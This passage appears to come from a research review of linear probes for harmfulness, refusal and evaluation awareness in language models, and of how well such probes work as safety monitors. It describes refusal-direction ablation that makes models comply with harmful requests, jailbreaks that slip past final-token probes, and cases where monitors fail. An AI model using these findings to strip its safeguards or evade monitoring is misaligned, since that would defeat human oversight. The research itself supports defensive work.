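Llorente-Saguer reports much better generalisation than either Wang and colleagues or Tsatsos. After stripping final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of 12 small models, then tested it on new prompts, including some from three datasets not used in the fitting. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the table gives the results by dataset.

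| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

In every row, XSTest's safe prompts were easier to separate from harmful prompts than Alpaca's were, even though they were meant to be the hard negatives. This is probably because they are hard to separate only from their unsafe contrasts. Without those contrasts, the comparison is between short questions from one dataset and instructions from another, which a probe can separate by style.

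*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows that wording alone is nearly enough to separate new AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe ones. Two text-only classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca scored 0.976 and 0.987 on this task. A probe that scores 0.998 does only slightly better, so its score is weak evidence that it detects anything other than wording.

The same problem affects false-alarm rates. Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. A false-alarm rate on XSTest depends on the probe, its training set and its threshold. A low rate doesn't guarantee that the probe can distinguish XSTest's safe prompts from their unsafe contrasts.

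### Same topic, different request

Schwarz's main experiment controls for topic by pairing each harmful test request with a harmless one on the same subject and in a similar form. For example, one request might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other for help adapting it for unauthorised use. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all of them. The main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs.

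Each of the five models had its own probe, a difference-in-means direction computed from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate batch of AdvBench prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed for the new test.

| | AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts | Twin-70 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| AUROC, text-only classifiers | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
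| Harmful requests flagged by the probes | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged by the probes | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests as harmful. It also flagged every harmful request, so a test on harmful prompts alone would not have revealed these errors.

Within a pair, however, the probes still scored the harmful request above its harmless partner 83% to 93% of the time. This can happen even when AUROC is poor. Suppose one pair, on malware, scores 5 for the harmful request and 4 for the harmless one, and another, on lock-picking, scores 3 and 2. Both pairs are in the right order, but the harmless malware request outscores the harmful lock-picking request, so AUROC is only 0.75 and no threshold classifies all four correctly. A probe that adds a large contribution from the topic to a smaller one from the request would behave like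 this.

The two text-only classifiers, trained on the same data as the probes, fell almost to chance. The probes beat the better one by 0.13 to 0.29, a much larger lead than on the easy comparison. This supports Tsatsos's finding that activations carry information beyond what a classifier using simple word counts can apply to new prompts.

Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations made the opposite mistake of missing harmful requests. They caught only 20% to 67% of them, though they flagged at most 21% of harmless ones.

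Changing the training data helped much more. On three of the models, Schwarz trained probes on some of the Twin-70 pairs and tested them on others, and AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Probes trained on Twin-70 also scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. These results are good evidence that probes need not learn shallow patterns.

This result is weaker evidence that the probes now detect harm. Text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs scored 0.908 to 0.955, so the wording still contained clues to the label. When Schwarz added activations to a text-based classifier, its predictions did not measurably improve. An automated judge found that only 72% of the pairs used the same form of request, so some of the clues may have come from differences in form.

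In a third approach, Schwarz fitted directions without training on the Twin-70 pairs, using a reference collection of 3,008 requests in 43 categories and adjusting for how widely each part of the activation varies. This method reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. At a threshold set on other reference requests, the better of two such methods and its close relative caught 87% to 97% of Twin-70's harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. The collection, the adjustment, the chat template and the way of averaging over tokens all differed from the main experiment, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. But it shows that the 69–99% false-alarm rate was not a limit of the models.

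### Reusing a probe on a successor model

If probes detect something stable in a model, they might still work after further training. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning generated by its stronger R1 model.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The intervals for XSTest include small losses, up to 0.045 in one model.

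A rotation of this size should do little damage in any case. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie d widths apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the activations form two round clouds and the line between their centres turns away from the probe by an angle θ, the distance that the probe can see shrinks to d·cos θ. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces this to 1.57, and AUROC falls only to 0.87.

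On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. One explanation is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

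A probe that responds to alarming wording in one model can still do so after transferring successfully to another. On the distilled models, the same probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, more than on the base models.

A harm direction can also fail to transfer from a base model to its chat version. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested, the base model's direction worked almost as well on the chat model. In the fourth, Gemma 3, chat training rotated the direction by 73 degrees. AUROC dropped by 0.057, and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 18%. A direction fitted to the chat model worked well, so the model still contained the information needed to detect harmful prompts.

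Even within one model, directions that classify harmful prompts well can differ by a large angle. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to activations at the last template token and another to the maximum of each activation coordinate over the prompt. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, yet each separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.90 when applied to the activations used to fit the other. Good classification therefore doesn't establish that a direction is the model's own representation of harm.

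### The same fault in probes for evaluation awareness

The same problem arises with probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Such a probe would be valuable because safety tests are misleading if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. However, the usual training data contrasts ordinary chat with benchmark questions, which tend to have a rigid format, often with multiple-choice answers.

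*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated context from format by using test and ordinary prompts, each in both benchmark and casual format. The test prompts in benchmark format came from standard knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, and those in casual format were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The ordinary prompts in casual format came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and another language model rewrote ShareGPT prompts as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts that two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

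| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's output tracked the prompt's format almost perfectly. Rewriting ordinary prompts in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on the output, so the probe was responding to layout, not tone. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the training prompts, so the probe could not have learned to rely on length.

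Training on all four combinations of format and label broke the link between them. It is less clear whether the second probe learned to detect tests. Its casual test prompts all came from MuTual, and a single opening line from a dialogue doesn't obviously look like a test. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the sources of its training data. Testing it on a fifth source, held out from training, would be a better check.

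Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the format problem in training by using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether they told the model it was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The resulting directions distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real conversations in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Differences in format may still have helped in that test, because the two sets of prompts came from different sources. The scores hardly predicted which replies would mention being tested, but steering along the directions made such remarks more common.

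### Probes as monitors

An operator who only wants to catch harmful requests can use a probe even if the model doesn't rely on the information the probe detects. But the probe's output must correlate with harm on the requests it will monitor, including those from people trying to evade it.

By this standard, some failures of interpretation don't matter. Llorente-Saguer's probes worked almost as well on models whose refusal direction had been removed as on ordinary chat models, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. An operator would want a monitor that keeps working when the model no longer refuses. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied a frozen probe to Llama models after a fine-tuning attack, and AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997. The same prompts were almost as separable in base models that had never had safety training, so the probe's success is little evidence about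 the effects of that training.

AUROC alone isn't enough to judge a monitor, because harmful requests are rare. Llorente-Saguer's best method had an average AUROC of 0.982 but caught only 80% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, the probe would catch about 800 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 13 flagged requests would be harmful. On the same data, a simpler difference-in-means direction had an AUROC 0.007 lower but caught 71%. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 30%, while WildGuard, with seven billion, caught 99.6%.

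A probe that raises false alarms can still be useful as a first stage that takes little compute and passes suspicious requests to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for this purpose, using activations from all layers at once. The probe resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, almost as well as separate classifiers built from small language models. Errors were also less correlated between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, and combining the two kinds improved robustness and reduced compute.

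In that comparison, Anthropic set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. This limit is strict for ordinary traffic, but it doesn't measure the error rate on hard negatives. If such prompts made up 0.2% of traffic and a probe flagged a third of them, they would add only 0.07 percentage points to the overall rate. The probe could therefore meet the 0.1% target while regularly blocking people such as security engineers and toxicologists. Tsatsos's probes had a large gap between the two rates, with false alarms on 0% to 3% of Alpaca prompts and 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

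Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a different failure. Its cyber-misuse probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash were effective and used little compute, but they became unreliable when the inputs changed. Probes trained on short inputs did not generalise to long ones, and training directly on long inputs took over ten times as much compute for similar results. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests for reliance on vocabulary with a set of harmless prompts full of biological terms, the kind of hard negatives a monitor for biological misuse would encounter.

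A monitor should also do better than the model's own refusals, which the operator already has and which catch harmful prompts with some false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many benign prompts as the model refuses, then compares how many harmful prompts each catches. The monitors caught no more than the refusals did. They could still be useful if they catch harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse, or if they work on a model that has stopped refusing.

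A probe that reads only the prompt cannot avoid some errors. Schwarz treats harmfulness as a function of the text, the user's intent and the context, which includes whether the user has permission. Two people can send the same request to test a server's defences, one with the owner's consent and one without. The prompt produces the same activations in both cases, so no probe can tell them apart, and the operator needs evidence from outside the conversation.

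## How token position and layer change the result

Probes read, and interventions change, vectors at the tokens and layers that researchers choose, so a study's findings depend on that choice. Zhao and colleagues make the most detailed case that the token matters, arguing that chat models represent harmfulness mainly at the last instruction token and refusal mainly at the last template token.

The study starts from the finding that leaving out the template tokens after the user's text reduced refusals of AdvBench's harmful instructions in all three models.

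| Model | Refusals with these tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The model processes the whole request in both cases, so the drop in refusals suggests that some of the computation behind refusal happens at the template tokens. The evidence is indirect because the unfamiliar format alone could also make refusals less likely.

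### Grouping by harm and grouping by refusal

To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues needed prompts on which harm and refusal disagree. At each layer, they computed the mean activation for harmful prompts that the model refused and the mean for harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored each new activation h:

s = cos(h, refused-harmful mean) − cos(h, answered-harmless mean)

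Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If s is positive, h is closer in direction to the refused harmful prompts. The table shows where the two kinds of mismatched prompt fell on average.

| Prompts | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | nearer the refused harmful prompts | nearer the answered harmless prompts |
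| Harmless but refused | nearer the answered harmless prompts | nearer the refused harmful prompts |

Zhao and colleagues found that the representations of prompts group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's response at the last template token. The grouping by refusal appeared in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in the later layers of Llama 2. They also checked the two tokens before the last instruction token and every template token after it. The last instruction token was the only position where both the harmful prompts the model accepted and the harmless prompts it refused grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

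The result for the last template token is unsurprising, since the model uses the activations there to predict the first word of its reply. The result for the last instruction token has another possible explanation. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, and so did some of the answered harmless prompts used to compute the comparison mean. A refused prompt could therefore fall on the harmless side because it is worded like other XSTest questions. Recomputing the mean without XSTest prompts would test this.

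### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each position and added it to the activations of harmless instructions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals for 94% of instructions at its best layer, layer 9, and the refusal direction caused them for 100% at layer 11. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

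The harmfulness and refusal directions are different vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2, but both make the model refuse ordinary prompts. The harmfulness direction might make the model treat an instruction as harmful, or it might be another way to trigger a refusal. The reply-inversion test distinguishes between these possibilities by making "No" the answer for harmless instructions.

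1. The researchers take an instruction such as "kill the lights in my room" and add a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no.
2. They run the model without steering. It should answer "No" for a harmless instruction and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
3. They add one of the directions to the activations, or subtract it, and record whether the answer changes.

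| Intervention | Prediction if the direction carries harmfulness | Prediction if it carries refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to a harmless instruction | changes to "Certainly" | stays "No" |
| Subtract it from a harmful instruction | changes to "No" | stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction produced the changes in the middle column, while the refusal direction mostly left the answers unchanged. However, subtracting the refusal direction from harmless instructions also tended to produce "Certainly", the answer that marks a request as harmful. Making a model less inclined to refuse is unlikely to make a harmless request seem more dangerous, so the refusal direction probably affects whether the reply sounds like acceptance or rejection.

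Zhao and colleagues tested the harmfulness and refusal directions under different conditions. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template tokens, because it had almost no effect when they restricted it to the instruction. At the template tokens, the refusal direction could push the model towards "No" without affecting how the model had processed the instruction.

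A second experiment removes that difference. The researchers took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several token positions and added each one only before the question. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, the direction from the last instruction token changed the most answers from "No" to "Certainly". This supports the claim that position matters. A random direction of the same length would be a useful further control, because disturbing the activations might change some answers by itself.

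The reply-inversion test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects and that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger stock refusals. But it doesn't distinguish harm from alarming wording, because a direction that made an instruction look alarmingly worded could also lead the model to answer "Certainly" when asked about harm.

The test also does not establish that there is a single harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the directions for other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. They then subtracted various harmfulness directions from prompts about hate, harassment and violence and counted how often the model answered "No" to the question about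 harm.

| Direction subtracted | "No" answers at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

All three models are old by current standards and have seven or eight billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues call the study an existence proof and warn that the findings may not hold in larger models. Even for these three, they had to reword the inversion question between models, because a model sometimes responded to the original instruction instead.

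### Fine-tuning and Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but their scores on the harmfulness measure at the last instruction token hardly changed, so a high score at that token is not enough to make a model refuse.

The fine-tuned model seems to have kept its representations of both harmfulness and refusal but changed how it responded to them. A direction computed at the last template token, from harmful instructions that the fine-tuned model now accepted, could still make it refuse harmless instructions. This effect weakened only slightly with more fine-tuning examples.

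Because the harmfulness score was stable, Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard. It averages s over all layers at the last instruction token and flags a prompt if the average is positive. They computed the harmful and harmless means from 100 examples each and compared the detector with Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text. Each cell in the table gives Latent Guard's accuracy first, then Llama Guard 3's.

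| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimised suffix | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreaks with a fixed framing text | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Harmless but refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |

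Latent Guard wins 11 of the 15 comparisons and loses three, with its largest loss on framed jailbreaks with Qwen2. It does worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages from a different source. There, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions correctly identified fewer safe messages and fewer unsafe ones than Llama Guard. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages, against 47.2% for Llama Guard, but wrongly flagged almost two-thirds of the safe ones.

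On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions of Latent Guard caught 20% to 53% of unsafe texts, depending on the category, while Llama Guard caught 50% to 94%. Adding about 50 examples from the relevant category raised Latent Guard's range to 83% to 96%. We would expect a detector to need examples from each category if the model represents different kinds of harm along different directions. Many of the texts are also not instructions, so the change of format may explain some of the misses.

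### Harm that a probe finds before the last token

Probing a single token near the end of a prompt relies on that token's activation still reflecting what came earlier. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tests this assumption on SafeSwitch, a safety system whose first stage is a probe at the prompt's final token. The second stage, which can produce a refusal, runs only if the probe flags the prompt.

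The study applied the same frozen probe to every token of jailbreaks that the system had missed. In many of them, the score was high over the words of the harmful request but fell sharply by the final token, after the surrounding jailbreak text. The misses were therefore partly due to the token position at which the score was read, and a low score at the final token doesn't mean the information was gone.

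Flagging a prompt whenever any token scores highly would catch these jailbreaks but cause false alarms. A probe that scores "kill" above its threshold would flag "kill a Python process" as well as "kill a person". *Before the Last Token* instead fits a statistical model to how activations change over the user's text. In all three language models tested, this method caught many of the missed jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts than the final-token probe did.

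Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, reach a different conclusion about position, with the last token giving the best results. Their detector follows a harm score through the layers at one token. They measure its performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 86.3 when reading the last token, 84.1 when averaging over all tokens, and 80.6 when reading the first token. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the last-token F1 to 81.5, so later text can weaken the signal in their experiments too.

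The first-token score is suspiciously high, because the first token is the same for every prompt in most chat formats, and even the first word of a request rarely shows whether it is harmful. The detector still scored 77.2 when random directions replaced the fitted ones, so something other than the harm directions must account for much of its performance. Small differences between positions therefore mean little here.

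### Where harm is readable and where ablation works

In amnesic probing, the layer where a probe worked best sometimes differed from the layer where removing the probed information did the most damage. Mohammad and Bayazıt make a similar comparison for harm. At each layer, they fitted a harm direction using both the difference between the class means and the spread of activations within each class. The component of harmful prompts' activations along these directions was close to zero in about the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and stayed high near the end.

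They then ablated the harm direction at a single layer while two models responded to 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse. The "steepest" layer in the table is the one where the harm score rises most, typically between layers 14 and 18.

| Layer of ablation | Refusals, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Steepest layer | 61.0% | 58.5% |
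| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Ablation at the steepest layer lowered the refusal rate by about 34 percentage points. Ablation at layers 4 and 30 lowered it by only 2.5 to 6.5 points, somewhat less than the 5 to 8 that the paper's text gives. Yet on both models, detectors built from the last third of the layers were slightly more accurate than those built from the middle third. A researcher who chose where to intervene based on detection accuracy could easily have picked too late a layer.

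This pattern may arise because later layers can rebuild a component that researchers remove early, as BERT's did in amnesic probing, and because by layer 30 the model may already have used the component to write a tendency to refuse along other directions. A probe can still detect the component at that layer.

The experiment has weaknesses. It includes no random-direction control. It also ablates a different vector at each layer, so the small effect at layer 4 may reflect a poor direction there rather than an unimportant layer. The researchers generated only 50 tokens per reply and used Llama Guard 3 to judge which replies were refusals. They report that the replies stayed coherent, which makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation for the results.

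*SafeDepth* (2026) finds a similar gap between what probes detect and how the model behaves, in a study of adaptive computation, where processing can vary by token. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. However, 62 of 200 harmful prompts led to harmful answers even though they still scored on the harmful side at layer 20. In some cases, changing one later decision about the processing path changed whether the model refused, even though the prompt had clearly scored as harmful at layer 16.

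### Attention recognises, the MLP writes refusal

Within a layer, the attention and MLP updates may play different roles in refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined them separately in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

To measure recognition, they trained linear probes on the updates themselves. To measure refusal, they passed the residual stream at each layer through the model's output layer, as if the computation ended there, and compared the scores z of two sets of words:

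R(h) = log Σ exp(z of each refusal word) − log Σ exp(z of each compliance word)

If each set has one word, with "Sorry" at 3 and "Sure" at 1, R is 3 − 1 = 2. The amount of refusal an update writes is the change in R when the model adds that update. If an MLP raises R by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

Probes on attention updates had a higher AUROC, averaged over layers, than probes on MLP updates in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. But MLP updates wrote more harm-selective refusal than attention updates did in all 18 chat models, mostly near the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing in base models and 64% in chat models. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, did not consistently make harm easier to decode.

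The early recognition that Weng and colleagues report is compatible with the near-zero harm scores that Mohammad and Bayazıt found in early layers, because a probe can use a small difference if it is reliable. But a probe for alarming words would also be expected to do well on early attention, so the "recognition" may partly be recognition of vocabulary.

The refusal measure is itself biased towards late layers, because the output layer is designed for the final residual stream and may give misleading results when applied to earlier ones. Weng and colleagues therefore compared refusal words with 16 matched sets of other words. In base models, the MLPs' effect on refusal words was about as strong as their effect on the other words (a ratio of 1.10), while in chat models it was about four times as strong (4.20). Late MLPs affect all kinds of output, but post-training made their effect on refusal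 words unusually large.

The researchers then tested whether attention acts through the MLPs. They paired harmful and harmless prompts and copied attention updates from one run into the other over a block of layers. This shifted R towards refusal or compliance, depending on which prompt the updates came from. They then repeated the copying while resetting either some later MLP updates or the attention updates at those same later layers to their original values. If attention acts through the MLPs, resetting the MLP updates should undo more of the shift than resetting the attention updates.

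| Model | Shift undone by resetting MLP updates | Shift undone by resetting attention updates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means the reset made the shift larger. In Llama, the copied attention updates came from layers 10 to 17, and the reset MLP updates came from layers 22 and 23.

The exact MLP layers matter less than one might conclude from the table. In a separate experiment with 100 pairs, Weng and colleagues compared the selected MLP layers with one random set of later MLP layers in each model. On Gemma, when copying from harmless to harmful prompts, the selected set undid 86.6% of the shift and the random set 84.4%. On Qwen3, the figures were 69.3% and 30.0%. Many late MLPs thus appear to write the refusal signal, at least in Gemma.

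The effect also appeared in complete replies. With attention updates copied from harmful prompts, Gemma refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14, and resetting the MLP updates reduced that to 16. But when Gemma reasoned before answering, copying attention updates raised refusals only from 8 to 9. On Qwen3.5 9B, copying did not increase refusals with or without reasoning. The link between attention and the MLPs is well supported for some models that answer directly, but these experiments provide little evidence about refusal in models that reason first.

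### Choosing the layer without inflating the result

Tsatsos chose his layer without using the test prompts, because the best test score favours lucky layers. A simple calculation shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a direction is useless at every layer, so its true AUROC is 0.5. With m harmful and n harmless test prompts, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

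or about 0.058 for 50 of each. The best of four independent layers would then score about 0.56 on average, and the best of 32 about 0.62. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the effective number is usually smaller than the actual one. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* estimates it at between 4 and 44.5 in the models of an earlier study of evaluation awareness.

The bias is small when the true AUROC is close to 1, since the score has little room to rise, but the location of the best layer can still be unreliable. When *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* resampled the test prompts for probes of evaluation awareness, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network and in one case across 83%. Many layers had nearly equal scores, so small changes in the data decided which one scored highest. A peak in AUROC at layer 14, for example, is not enough to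 show that a model represents a concept at that layer.

The remedy is to fit the probe on one set of prompts, choose the layer on a second and report the result on a third. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, followed this procedure and criticised earlier work for choosing layers on the whole test set. In most of their experiments, they fitted a direction at every layer to 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts and picked the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 others. They then trained a classifier at that layer and tested it on the remaining prompts, repeating this over four splits.

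A layer chosen using only 100 prompts may not be the best one. If the true AUROC is 0.90, the measured AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.03 with 50 prompts of each kind, so layers that differ by only 0.01 are hard to rank, even though each is tested on the same prompts. The final test is still fair because it uses none of the prompts used to choose the layer.

This procedure selects a layer for detecting unsafe prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt's results suggest that a researcher who wants to change refusals should instead choose the layer by the effect of the intervention, again using separate data to choose the layer and to measure the effect. Weng and colleagues separated their data this way when they compared resetting MLPs with resetting attention, using 50 pairs of prompts to choose the layers and 50 others to measure the effects. Zhao and colleagues' steering figures of 94% and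 100% are the best results over all layers, so a layer fixed in advance would probably have done somewhat worse.

### The wording behind a direction

Even with the token and layer fixed, the direction depends on how researchers word the contrast. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* paired each of six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and left the task text unchanged. This gave 36 directions for each of ten models. Two directions computed from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. When the wording differed, the similarity was 0.37.

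The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on which of the 36 contrasts the researcher used. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being evaluated, and both results lie within this range.

A direction can therefore be stable and still reflect the wording of the prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt refitted their harm directions on different random samples of the training data and found cosine similarities above 0.97, which they took as a sign of genuine structure. But the samples came from one dataset and largely overlapped, so the result shows only that the estimate is precise. Comparing directions fitted to harmful and harmless prompts from different sources would be a better test.

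The study of wording concerned evaluation awareness, and the effect could be smaller for harm, where the prompts differ in content. The study included a limited check on refusal, using the harmful and harmless instructions from Arditi and colleagues. A text-only classifier separated these with an AUROC of 0.993, so the direction's near-perfect score was weak evidence that it detected anything beyond wording. The study estimates that comparing models reliably on evaluation awareness would require about nine different contrasts, even on generous assumptions about how much the models differ.

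## Removing and adding a direction

A direction computed from activations may not be one the model uses, even when researchers choose the prompts, token and layer carefully. They can test this by removing the direction (ablation) to see whether a behaviour depends on it, and by adding it (steering) to see whether it can produce the behaviour.

Steering is the easier test to pass. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation has a component above 10 along some direction u, and this component is 20 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. A researcher's estimate of u is a direction v, 60 degrees away, so the cosine between them is 0.5. Steering along v with α = 100 adds 100 × 0.5 = 50 along u, and the model refuses everything. Ablation does much less. If a harmful prompt's activation is simply 20 along u, its component along v is 20 × 0.5 = 10, and removing that takes away only 10 ×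 0.5 = 5 along u. The remaining 15 is enough for the model to refuse. In general, if θ is the angle between v and u,

steering adds α cos θ along u

ablation leaves a share 1 − cos² θ of the component along u

Adding the direction with a large α can make up for a poor estimate of u, but ablation has no coefficient to increase. Even if the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with u, ablating it leaves 19% of the component along u.

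Neither test identifies what u represents. The results would be the same whether u represented harm, danger or a tendency to begin the reply with "I'm sorry".

### The founding study

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token after the instruction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidates. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to pick the candidate that best prevented refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing the model little in other ways.

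To compare candidates quickly, they looked only at the first token of the reply. If P is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a model's refusals, such as "I" in Gemma 2B, the score is

log(P / (1 − P))

This is 0 when P is 0.5 and about 2.2 when P is 0.9. The procedure therefore favours directions that strongly affect how replies begin.

The main tests used new prompts and complete replies. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token reduced refusals, and a separate safety classifier rated many of the resulting replies unsafe. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless Alpaca instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be "potentially harmful".

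In a further test on 159 HarmBench requests, the effect of ablation depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's text. The table gives the share of requests for which a classifier judged that the model gave the harmful answer.

| Model | No ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, default system prompt | Ablation, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
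| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal, but the Llama 2 results suggest that it is necessary only under some conditions. The ablated Llama 2 models still gave few harmful answers when used with their default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, so something other than the ablated direction must have been limiting those answers. The researchers' further analysis suggests that the wording of the system prompt doesn't fully explain the gap between the two model families, and that they may respond differently to system prompts in general.

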